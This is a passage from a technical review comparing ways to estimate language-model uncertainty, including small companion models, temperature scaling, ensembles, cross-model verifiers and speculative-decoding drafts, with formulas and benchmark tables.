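| Laplace-LoRA | 1 plus derivatives | 1.212 | 0.401 | 1.419 | 0.602 | 0.308 | 0.259 |
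| Ensemble of two | 2 | 1.682 | 0.538 | 1.925 | 0.750 | 0.319 | 0.295 |
| BLoB | 10 | 1.347 | 0.183 | 0.361 | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.136 |

Temperature scaling beat IB-EDL on five of the six datasets, even though two of IB-EDL's developers also worked on the Duo study. It beat Laplace-LoRA and the ensemble on all six. This makes temperature scaling the most important baseline for judging the smaller model's benefit, and any competing method tested without its own temperature scaling is at a disadvantage.

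Akturk and colleagues ran Laplace-LoRA with its default settings, which use only the training data, while the Duo also used the labelled validation set. When they added a temperature to Laplace-LoRA, its NLL fell to about 0.48 on CSQA, 0.26 on RACE and 0.17 on SciQ, almost the same as the Duo's. The Duo kept a clearer lead on ARC-C and OBQA. Yang and colleagues had similarly found, in tests with Llama-2-7B, that when Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling could both use validation labels, Laplace-LoRA had a slightly lower NLL on all six question sets, for example 0.86 against 0.90 on ARC-C.

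BLoB had the lowest NLL on every set except ARC-C, although its lead on ARC-E was within the variation between seeds. It was also about one percentage point more accurate than the Duo on CSQA and OBQA. The Duo adds 0.22 times the base model's FLOPs and BLoB adds 9 times, so the Duo's total compute is about an eighth of BLoB's. The Duo provided between 29% and 47% of BLoB's improvement over temperature scaling on CSQA, OBQA, RACE and SciQ. An operator with 20% more compute available would get a useful share of BLoB's benefit from a Duo, but BLoB is usually the better choice for one who can run ten passes.

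BLoB can also run with fewer passes. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested it on ARC-C with Llama-2-7B, where ordinary fine-tuning gave an NLL of 2.85. BLoB lowered this to 0.78 with ten passes and 0.90 with five. A single pass with the average weights gave 1.19, achieving 80% of the ten-pass improvement with no extra compute when answering. Akturk and colleagues compare the Duo only with the ten-pass version. They did not test a single pass followed by temperature scaling, which would use less compute than a Duo and might do as well.

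The paper describes the Duo as lying on or near the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on both compute and quality. This is a fair summary of its NLL results, but on RACE, temperature scaling had a slightly lower average ECE than the Duo and used less compute.

### The ensemble without a temperature

The two-member ensemble combines two copies of Qwen2-7B with different adapters, so it is a small LoRA ensemble. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) proposed these ensembles in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* to save storage. A 13-billion-parameter model takes up 25 gigabytes, while each extra adapter adds only 30 megabytes. Every member still needs its own pass through the model. In their experiments, the ensembles usually improved accuracy and ECE, but ensembling alone did not stop the NLL from rising as training continued.

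The Duo had a much lower NLL and ECE than the ensemble in every setting that Akturk and colleagues tried, and it used about 60% as much compute in the main experiment. But a single model with temperature scaling also beat the ensemble in every setting. The researchers averaged the probabilities of the ensemble's two members and scored the average without fitting a temperature to it.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, explain why this matters. Averaging probabilities lowers confidence whether or not lower confidence is appropriate, and the amount depends only on how much the members differ. They measure overconfidence on yes-or-no questions with a score that is zero for a calibrated model and positive for an overconfident one. For two members with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the ensemble's score is the average of the members' scores minus

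$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_1 - p_2)^2\bigr]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over questions. If the members give a wrong answer probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, the correction for that question is only 0.0002. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting point will often be this similar, so their average stays almost as overconfident as they are.

If the members are already calibrated, averaging instead makes the ensemble underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery show both effects with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.

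| Method | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| One network, temperature-scaled | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Ensemble of separately scaled networks | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 3.4% | 0.77 |

The unscaled ensemble has a much worse ECE than one scaled network, even though its NLL is far lower and its accuracy is 78.4% compared with 70.8%. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first, then fitting one temperature to the result. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that a shared temperature works almost equally well before or after averaging, but that scaling each member separately does not help the ensemble.

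A Duo is already consistent with this advice, because its weights are fitted to the combined output. The ensemble's combined output was not fitted in the comparison, so the result doesn't show that adding a small model is better than adding a second large one. A fair test would fit one temperature to the ensemble's combined output on the same validation questions. The ensemble could still do worse than the Duo, since its members share a starting point, but nobody has reported such a test.

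### When the companion's weight falls to zero

Akturk and colleagues also trained models with each rival method and built Duos from them. These Duos had a lower NLL than the rival method alone in all 18 cases and a lower ECE in 17. For Laplace-LoRA, most of the gain again came from rescaling. IB-EDL's confidence needed little rescaling, and adding the companion lowered its NLL by up to 0.064 more than temperature scaling did.

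Pairing BLoB with a smaller model brought small gains except on ARC-C, where NLL fell from 1.347 to 0.443. The fitted base weight on ARC-C was 0.23, equivalent to a temperature above 4, so BLoB's poor result without the companion was probably due mostly to uncorrected overconfidence. On RACE and SciQ, the companion's weight fell to the optimiser's minimum, effectively zero, so the Duo was effectively BLoB with temperature scaling.

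This is how the safeguard that Zhou and colleagues described is meant to work. If the weight is zero, an operator can remove the companion and save its compute. Because the fit doesn't allow negative weights, a zero could also mean that subtracting the companion's logits would have lowered the NLL slightly.

### What the experiments did not test

Akturk and colleagues measured accuracy, NLL and ECE, but not AUROC or selective prediction. Adding the smaller model lowered NLL mainly on questions where the answer didn't change, which suggests that it also improved how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. But the results don't show how many more questions a system could answer at a fixed accuracy, which was the most useful gain for image classifiers.

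They also tested each Duo on the same kind of questions they had used to fit its weights. Calibration can worsen when the questions change. Yang and colleagues trained a model on OBQA and tested it on law questions from MMLU. Its ECE rose from 6.4% to 24.7% with Laplace-LoRA and from 16.1% to 35.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. A Duo's calibration could worsen in a similar way because its weights are fixed.

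The largest model in the Duo experiments has 8 billion parameters. Akturk and colleagues did not test frontier models, saying this would require much more compute and access to closed models. The models they tested chose an answer letter in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning, whereas current models often reason at length before answering. A companion might help a much stronger base model less, or it might need to read the base model's reasoning to help at all.

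The method also depends on a fixed list of options. In free-form answers, two models can express the same answer in different words, so there is no common set of logits to add together. The companion then has to contribute in another way, for example by reading the base model's answer and estimating how likely it is.

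## A second language model checking free-form answers

A Duo needs a fixed list of options, which free-form answers don't have. Two models that split text into the same tokens could combine their logits at every step while writing, but that would give a confidence for each word of one wording, not for the answer itself. For example, "Chris Rea" and "It was Chris Rea" are the same answer, but a language model gives each wording its own probability.

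Researchers have tried two substitutes. In one, each model writes several answers, and a program measures how often the answers agree. In the other, the second model reads the base model's answer once and calculates how probable the answer's words are.

### Self-consistency and semantic entropy

The first substitute builds on self-consistency, which needs only the base model. The model answers the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. If most of the answers mean the same thing, that shared answer is more likely to be right.

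A program then has to recognise different wordings of one answer. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, use a small entailment model, which takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. For m answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, these estimates E form an m-by-m table called the self-entailment matrix. The simplest score is one minus its average:

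$$D_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k} E(a_j, a_k)$$

Semantic entropy is a widely used alternative. It groups answers with the same meaning and calculates $-\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$, where $q_c$ is the share of answers in group c. It is 0 when all the answers have the same meaning and 2.30 when ten answers all have different meanings.

Both scores can fail, as one of Xue and colleagues' examples shows. They asked Llama-3-70B who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". The correct answer is Chris Rea, but the model named Elkie Brooks in nine of its ten answers. A perfect entailment model would find that 82 of the 100 pairs of answers agree, giving a $D_{\text{self}}$ of 0.18 (the measured value was 0.183). Semantic entropy would be 0.33. Both scores are low, so the wrong answer looks reliable. A weaker model, Mixtral-8x7B, named Chris Rea all ten times. Comparing its answers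 with Llama's produces a cross-entailment matrix, from which the same formula gives a distance, $D_{\text{cross}}$, of 0.922.

Self-consistency also takes a lot of compute. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for three open-weight models on health questions. Self-consistency had an average AUROC of 0.63 with two samples and 0.72 with eight. Asking the model once to state its confidence gave 0.70, and combining stated confidence with agreement between two samples gave 0.76. That combination is therefore worth trying before drawing many samples.

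### What a second model adds

Xue and colleagues estimated how much scores based on the self-entailment matrix could improve. They trained a graph neural network, which can learn a wide range of functions of the matrix, to predict from labelled examples whether an answer was wrong. For three base models and two sets of questions, the best existing score performed almost as well as the network, so they conclude that self-consistency is close to its performance limit. However, a better network might perform better, and the estimated limit doesn't cover methods that use information outside the matrix, such as the base model's logits, which could still improve the results.

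Giving the network the cross-entailment matrix as well raised its AUROC. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, AUROC rose even when the second model was weaker than the base model, Llama-3-70B. A weighted average, $(1-\lambda)D_{\text{self}} + \lambda D_{\text{cross}}$, came close to the network's improved AUROC. The weight λ serves the same purpose as a Duo's fusion weights, and intermediate values worked best.

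### Calling the companion only when needed

Xue and colleagues also propose a procedure that uses the second model, which they call the verifier, only for doubtful answers:

1. The base model writes ten answers. If $D_{\text{self}}$ is below a lower threshold, the system accepts the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, the system flags the answer as probably wrong.
2. If $D_{\text{self}}$ is between the two, the verifier writes ten answers of its own.
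3. The system accepts the base model's answer if $D_{\text{cross}}$ is below a third threshold, and flags it otherwise.

The operator chooses p, the share of questions sent to the verifier. Xue and colleagues estimate the extra compute, relative to self-consistency alone, as p times the verifier's parameter count divided by the base model's. A 13-billion-parameter verifier that checks half of a 70-billion-parameter model's answers would add about 9%.

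They tested 20 pairings of five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The table shows the share of questions that had to go to the verifier to get most of the AUROC gain it could provide. The full gain was about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions.

| Share of the full gain | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48.5% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
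| 80% | 62.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| 90% | 83.0% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 72.0% |

The procedure therefore achieves 95% of the gain with 13.5–28% less verifier compute. However, all these results use Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the study, as the verifier, and the saving is relative to calling it on every question. Using it to check 72% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers would still add about seven times the compute of self-consistency.

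With weaker verifiers, such as Llama-2-13B checking Llama-3-70B, AUROC first rose as more questions went to the verifier, then fell. The last step of the procedure doesn't use $D_{\text{self}}$, so when a weak verifier checks every answer, the result depends on that verifier alone. Restricting it to doubtful answers improves the results and saves compute. With the best share of questions sent to the verifier, every pairing did better than self-consistency alone. Llama-3-70B was the best verifier for a large compute budget and Mixtral-8x7B for a small one, because Mixtral uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token.

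Choosing the thresholds requires labelled examples. Xue and colleagues used 400 questions per dataset and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was right. Thresholds chosen on one set of questions worked almost as well on other questions from the same dataset. They didn't test the thresholds on a different kind of question.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes a more general version of this design, in which a weak verifier's score determines whether the system accepts an answer, rejects it or calls a stronger verifier.

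### Confident answers that are wrong

Accepting every answer with a low $D_{\text{self}}$ misses errors that the base model repeats consistently. If the lower threshold were 0.2, the system would accept the answer "Elkie Brooks" without checking it with Mixtral. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the rule in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. Among the 5% of answers with the strongest self-agreement, they found that other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

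Both findings can be true. Suppose 50 of a base model's 1,000 most confident answers are wrong. A weak companion disagrees with 45 of those, but also with 380 of the 950 right answers. About 11% of the answers it disagrees with are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. This difference helps rank the answers, but rejecting every answer the companion disagrees with would discard about eight right answers for each wrong one. Disagreement from a weak companion should therefore lower the confidence in a consistent answer, for example through a weighted average, but not be enough to reject it.

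Hamidieh and colleagues' own score is one minus the average similarity s between the base model's answers $a_j$ and the other models' answers $b_k$. It splits into two parts:

$$1 - \overline{s(a_j, b_k)} = \bigl[1 - \overline{s(a_j, a_k)}\bigr] + \bigl[\overline{s(a_j, a_k)} - \overline{s(a_j, b_k)}\bigr]$$

The first part is the disagreement among the base model's own answers. The second is the additional disagreement between its answers and those of other models. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned.

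One study compared ten answers from one model with ten answers from five models, two from each. The five models came from different developers and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across ten tasks, the cross-model score had a higher AUROC than the single-model score in 42 of 50 combinations of model and task. With all the results pooled, AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.746. More samples from one model did not close the gap. On TriviaQA, scores based on one answer from each of the five models ranked answers better than scores based on 20 answers from any single model.

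Llama-3.1-8B accounted for five of the eight exceptions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was the most accurate of the five models, and its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Each task had only 100 prompts, so any single result is uncertain, but equal weighting risks this kind of drop when the other models are weaker. The method also helps less when a question has many good answers, because two summaries of an article, for example, can differ without either being wrong.

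In one of their experiments, a single companion 0.43 times the size of Mistral-7B still improved on self-consistency, although larger companions helped more on TriviaQA. In another, four companions with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved the ranking of answers from Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA.

Small companion models can reduce compute if their answers replace some of the base model's. If all answers are equally long, two from a 32-billion-parameter model and two from each of four 8-billion-parameter models take about 40% of the compute of ten from the large model. The five models still have to fit in memory. On a single GPU, Hamidieh and colleagues' method took 392 seconds with five models of similar size because the GPU had to load each model in turn, compared with 244 seconds for ten answers from one model. With five GPUs, the method took 78 seconds.

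### Reading the answer once

Gorbett and Jana avoid sampling altogether. Their verifier reads the question x and the base model's answer, which consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, in one prefill pass. At each position it gives a probability $p_v$ to every possible token. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) measures how improbable the actual tokens are:

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

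Cross-model entropy (CME) measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability over all tokens u, whichever one the base model chose:

$$\mathrm{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{u} p_v(u \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p_v(u \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the verifier gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.02, CMP is 4.1. If the last probability were 0.9 instead, CMP would be 1.2. In the first case, CME would be low if the verifier put nearly all of the third token's remaining 0.98 on one alternative, and high if it spread that probability over many.

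Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The table compares the average AUROC over all pairs with the AUROC obtained from the entropy of the base model's own predictions.

| Test | Base model's entropy | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with a source passage | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
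| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

The clear gain is on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter rather than free text, and a Duo could sum the two models' logits. On the three free-text tests, the best cross-model measure was at most 0.04 better than the base model's own entropy, and it was worse on TriviaQA without a passage.

A correct answer can get a high CMP because its wording is unlikely under the verifier, even when the verifier would give the same answer in other words.

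Averaging over a long answer can also hide an error. If a verifier gives each of 250 tokens a probability of 0.9, CMP is 1.11. Lowering one of those probabilities to 0.02 raises CMP only to 1.13. But scoring just the final number on GSM8K did not help, with an average AUROC over eight pairs of 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the full solution. This is likely because the verifier has just read the faulty working, which makes the wrong result look probable.

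### Reading compared with writing

Gorbett and Jana also compared their measures with methods that require more work. These averages cover pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the base model's by more than five percentage points.

| Method | Extra work | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the verifier whether the answer is correct | Verifier reads once | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
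| CME | Verifier reads once | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| CMP | Verifier reads once | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Compare the two models' answers | Verifier writes one answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | Base model writes ten answers | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Having the verifier write its own answer gave a higher AUROC than either reading measure on all four tests. Reading is faster but saves hardly any FLOPs, so an operator who can tolerate the delay should first consider simply comparing the two answers.

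The GSM8K figure of 0.898 is less impressive than it looks because the most accurate verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 90% of the problems. Comparing answers with it is close to checking them against an answer key, and an operator with such a verifier could use its answers instead.

### Whether the verifier has to be stronger

Every verifier in Gorbett and Jana's study was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so their results do not show that a smaller, weaker companion is enough. They list this as a limitation. Having a strong model check a weak one can improve the weak model's results, but it is not a way to estimate a large model's uncertainty with little extra compute. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o performed as well checking a small model's mathematics solutions as it did writing its own, using 193 tokens per problem instead of 483.

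The closest matches in Gorbett and Jana's results are the five cases where the verifier was at most five percentage points more accurate than the base model. In all five, CMP had a lower AUROC than the base model's own entropy. The worst result was for Qwen2.5-7B checking Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with a passage, where the AUROC was 0.42 for CMP and 0.85 for entropy. Gorbett and Jana did not test a weighted combination of the two signals, which could still outperform entropy alone even though CMP is worse by itself.

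They argue that on MMLU, choosing a checker from a different model family matters more than choosing a more accurate one. CMP's AUROC had almost no correlation with the accuracy gap between the two models (0.12), and the best pair, OLMo-3-7B checked by Qwen2.5-7B, had models of similar size from different families. On TriviaQA with a passage, AUROC tended to be higher when the gap was larger (correlation 0.63).

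More direct comparisons in the same data favor verifiers from the same family. Two small models, Llama-1B and Qwen-0.5B, each had one large verifier from their own family and one from the other's. The verifier from the same family had the higher AUROC in all seven comparisons, although one was practically a tie. For Llama-1B on MMLU, Llama-3-8B scored 0.817 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.786, even though the Qwen verifier was ten points more accurate. Similar phrasing within a family could explain this on free text, but not on MMLU. The case for choosing a verifier from another family is therefore weaker than the correlations suggest.

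### Weaker models that score a stronger one

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, provide early evidence that a much weaker model's confidence can help estimate a stronger model's uncertainty. They took multiple-choice answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available, and confidence scores from Llama 2. Each score was Llama 2's confidence in its own answer, produced without access to GPT-4's, so it mainly indicated how hard the question was.

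The measure was accuracy averaged over all coverage levels. Ranking GPT-4's answers at random would give 73.5%. Ranking them by GPT-4's stated confidence gave 80.5%, and ranking them by the confidence of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave 82.1%. Combining the two confidence scores gave 83.4%, slightly better than self-consistency with five GPT-4 samples (82.8%). The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered only 47% of questions correctly, but its confidence was about as useful as GPT-4's own, or more useful.

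Much of the gain came from breaking ties between GPT-4's confidence scores. GPT-4's confidence was exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, and giving Llama 2's score a weight of 0.001 was enough to separate those questions. The benefit could be smaller if the base model already gives fine-grained confidence scores.

The most relevant recent test is by Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*. Open-weight models, mainly Qwen3-32B, read tool calls written by frontier models. A tool call is a structured instruction to another program, for example to refund a customer. One of their scores is essentially CMP restricted to the values in the call, such as the amount. Another corrects for values that are common whatever the user asked. It subtracts the value's log-probability without the user's request from its log-probability with it:

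$$\ln p(\text{value} \mid \text{request}) - \ln p(\text{value} \mid \text{no request})$$

If the request raises the probability of a $50 refund from 0.1 to 0.6, the score is 1.8. If it raises the probability that the currency is dollars from 0.93 to 0.95, the score is only 0.02.

On one set of tool calls, this corrected score had an AUROC of 0.72–0.79 for three audited models, 0.07–0.28 higher than that of the models' stated confidence. It also outperformed self-consistency by 0.14 and 0.19 for two closed frontier models. Those models repeated the same call 94–96% of the time, so sampling them five times added little information. For models whose calls varied more, self-consistency was just as good.

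Zhao and colleagues also asked the reading model for a yes-or-no verdict on each call and used the probability of "yes". Over five datasets, this was only 0.02 better than stated confidence. Larger reading models gave better verdicts, but doubling the model's size did not improve results based on the probability of the values. A small reading model should therefore score the probability of the words instead of judging the answer. Direct questions also gave poor results in Gorbett and Jana's table.

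This evidence is a limited test of using a small model to check a larger one. The reader model's 32 billion parameters are few only compared with a frontier model's, and one of the audited models appears to have had only 20 billion. An AUROC of 0.825 on difficult programming problems, compared with 0.598 for stated confidence, came from a larger reader. Tool calls also have a fixed format, so a correct call can be worded in fewer ways than a correct sentence. The method failed on a benchmark where most errors were omissions, because a reader can score only what the base model wrote.

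Training the reader may reduce the need for a large one. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) trained error detectors on the internal activity of seven readers. The detectors' scores differed by only 2.3 percentage points, although the largest reader was 18 times the size of the smallest. However, training required about 72,000 labelled examples.

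### Cost and evidence for a small companion

The table shows each step's compute as a share of the base model's compute for a single answer. It assumes a 70-billion-parameter base model, a 13-billion-parameter companion, 20 tokens in the question, 20 tokens in each answer, and two FLOPs per parameter per token.

| Extra work | Increase in FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Companion reads the question and answer once | 19% |
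| Companion writes one answer | 19% |
| Companion writes ten answers | 102% |
| Entailment model compares ten answers with ten others | 129% |
| Base model writes ten more answers | 500% |

The entailment model has only about 0.9 billion parameters, but it processes 100 pairs of answers. Xue and colleagues leave this step out of their estimate because they assume very long questions, which would make its share of the compute negligible. With short questions, the step takes more compute than the companion uses to write its answers. Checking half of the answers with the companion then adds about 18% to the compute of self-consistency, twice what their formula gives. Hamidieh and colleagues mostly use an embedding model instead, which processes each answer once rather than each pair.

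Comparing sampled answers has the best evidence among ways to use a weaker companion model to check free-form answers. Only the companion's part takes little compute, so the method suits operators who already sample the base model several times. They can add the companion for about a fifth more compute, or replace some of the base model's answers with the companion's.

An operator who runs the base model once would prefer to have the companion read the answer, which adds 19% to the compute. The evidence that this works with a weaker companion comes mainly from tool calls. For ordinary prose, the operator would need to test it on a few hundred labelled answers. The same test could include a companion that writes one answer of its own, which takes about the same compute.

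## Draft models used to estimate a larger model's uncertainty

Some systems already run a small draft model alongside a large language model to generate text faster. If the draft model could also indicate when the large model was likely to be wrong, estimating uncertainty might take little extra compute. In the main test of this idea, six draft models detected wrong answers about as well as running the large model three times with noise added to its weights. But the six draft models added at least 75% to the compute of running the large model once, and draft models with no special training did just as well.

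### Speculative decoding

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced speculative decoding, in which a draft model generates a few tokens and the base model checks them all in one pass, instead of running once for each token. The base model accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the base model gives the token and q is the probability the draft model gave it. At the first rejection, the base model discards the remaining drafted tokens and draws a replacement from a distribution adjusted so that the text has exactly the same distribution as if the base model had written it alone.

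This speeds up text generation but doesn't reduce computation. If the draft model proposes five tokens at a time and the base model accepts each with probability 0.8, generation is up to 3.7 times as fast, but the base model performs 63% more operations because it checks some tokens that it then discards.

### Two parts of the estimate

*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses draft models to estimate the base model's epistemic uncertainty about each token. In theory, many versions of the base model could fit its training data equally well. Epistemic uncertainty is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between these versions' predictions and their mean, $p_T$. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(a\|b) = \sum_y a(y)\ln[a(y)/b(y)]$, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when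 they are the same.

Running many versions of a large model would take too much compute, so Park and colleagues replace them with K drafts, whose predictions are $q_1, \dots, q_K$:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\|p_T)$$

Let $q_{\text{mix}}$ be the average of the drafts' predictions. The logarithm in each KL term splits into two:

$$\ln\frac{q_k}{p_T} = \ln\frac{q_k}{q_{\text{mix}}} + \ln\frac{q_{\text{mix}}}{p_T}$$

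Averaging over the drafts gives

$$\hat{U} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\|q_{\text{mix}}) + \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{mix}}\|p_T)$$

The first term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the drafts' predictions differ from each other. The second measures how far the average of those predictions is from the base model's prediction.

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and two drafts give the first one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If $p_T$ gives the first token 0.8, the disagreement term is 0.10 and the distance term is 0.03, so the estimate is 0.13.

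Calculating $p_T$ exactly would also require many versions of the base model. Park and colleagues instead train one more model of the same size to approximate $p_T$. At each step, they train this model to match randomly perturbed copies of the base model, so it gradually learns the copies' average prediction.

### Whether drafts can stand in for versions of the base model

The split is exact, but the step before it assumes that the drafts vary around $p_T$ as plausible versions of the base model would. The estimate is accurate only if this assumption holds.

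The estimate can be too low or too high. If every draft reproduced $p_T$ perfectly, the estimate would be zero however uncertain the base model was. If every draft gave a token a probability of 0.6 and $p_T$ gave it 0.95, the estimate would be 0.56 because the drafts were worse at predicting the token, even if all versions of the base model agreed on 0.95.

In *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that current drafts shared the base model's top choice for about 70% or more of tokens, but gave that choice a lower probability than the base model did. Lowering the drafts' temperature increased the number of tokens per check by up to about 10%, so part of the difference between the drafts' and base models' probabilities is ordinary miscalibration.

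The distance between the draft's and the base model's predictions can also grow as the base model becomes more certain. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) reports that the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's predictions fell over long answers. Over the same range, the probability its draft gave to the base model's top choice fell from about 6% to 0.2%. An uncertainty estimate based on distance from this draft would have risen when it should probably have fallen.

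Disagreement among small drafts may overstate the larger model's uncertainty, because smaller models tend to disagree more with each other. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found that disagreement among similar models of the same size fell with the number of parameters N roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, with γ between 0.08 and 0.20. By this rule, models with 1 billion parameters would disagree 1.2 to 1.5 times as much as models with 8 billion.

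Models that share more of their training before separating disagree less. Park and colleagues' drafts are all LoRA fine-tunes of one small model, so their disagreement would understate the larger model's uncertainty. Disagreement also doesn't reveal errors that all the models share. The estimate may still be useful for ranking tokens by uncertainty, but there is little reason to trust its absolute size.

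### Adding noise to the base model

Park and colleagues compare their method with *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which estimates uncertainty without a second model. *TokUR* adds small random changes to some of the weight matrices in the base model's attention layers. The changes are low-rank, meaning they affect only a few directions in each matrix (eight by default).

The unmodified model writes the answer, and two noisy copies of the model then predict each token in it. A token's epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the copies' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions, with noisy copies used in place of drafts. The answer's score is the sum of its tokens' epistemic uncertainties.

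The sum depends heavily on the answer's length, since each token adds to it. When Llama-3.2-1B solved problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting wrong answers. Using length alone, and treating longer answers as more likely to be wrong, gave 0.76.

Nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty of an 8-billion-parameter model, so Park and colleagues also simulate it, using three noisy copies of the base model. This simulated uncertainty is the reference that their drafts are meant to match, and it depends on the amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues found that measured uncertainty rose steadily with the strength of the noise, then sharply above about 0.2. A draft that closely matches the reference has therefore reproduced another approximation, whose scale depends on the noise level the researchers chose.

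### Training drafts on separate data

The base model in the main experiment is Llama-3.1-8B, and the drafts are versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The base model wrote four answers to each training question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Park and colleagues then trained drafts on separate subsets of these answers, hoping that the drafts would learn different but reasonable ways to imitate the base model.

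The table compares these drafts with several alternatives. RMSE (root mean squared error) measures the typical gap between a token's estimated and reference uncertainty. Rank correlation measures how closely the estimates match the reference in ordering tokens by uncertainty. GKD and MiniLLM are existing methods that train a draft on text the draft generates.

| Drafts | RMSE | Rank correlation |
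|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.327 | 0.878 |
| GKD | 0.311 | 0.898 |
| MiniLLM | 0.303 | 0.899 |
| Same data, noise in starting weights | 0.317 | 0.916 |
| Separate data, noise in starting weights | 0.314 | 0.918 |
| Separate data, no added noise | 0.204 | 0.917 |

Leaving out the noise in the drafts' starting weights seems to matter more than dividing the training data. Park and colleagues credit the low RMSE of 0.204 to separate data, but their results give this little support. Drafts with separate data and noisy starting weights did no better than the other methods. Three drafts trained on a single part of the data had an RMSE of 0.205. One trained draft, run three times with added noise, had an RMSE of 0.212, which gave 93% of the improvement over untrained drafts. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, using more parts of the data made the RMSE slightly worse.

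The last three methods also rank tokens almost equally well, so their RMSE may differ mostly because their estimates are on different scales. Multiplying the estimates by one fitted number might largely correct this.

### Detecting wrong answers

Park and colleagues also ran a more useful test, which checks whether the estimates identify wrong answers. They sampled the base model's answers to the GSM8K test questions and combined the token estimates into one score per answer. The table also lists each method's compute, measured as the number of parameters the system runs per token. The compute figure for the drafts includes one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model.

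| Method | AUROC | Parameters run per token | Relative to one 8B pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three noisy 8B passes (TokUR) | 0.782 | 24 billion | 3.00 |
| Six untrained 3B drafts | 0.785 | 26 billion | 3.25 |
| Six trained 3B drafts | 0.784 | 26 billion | 3.25 |
| Six trained 1B drafts | 0.778 | 14 billion | 1.75 |

All four scores are nearly the same. Training the drafts brought their estimates much closer to the reference but did not help them rank right answers above wrong ones. The trained 1B drafts were further from the reference than the untrained 3B drafts (an RMSE of 0.444 against 0.327), yet detected errors almost as well. Matching the simulated uncertainty therefore seems to matter little for detecting errors.

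Training the drafts may have helped calibration. After Park and colleagues fitted a logistic function to turn scores into probabilities, ECE was 5.8% with trained drafts and 7.6% with untrained ones. The Brier scores were almost identical, at 0.148 and 0.149.

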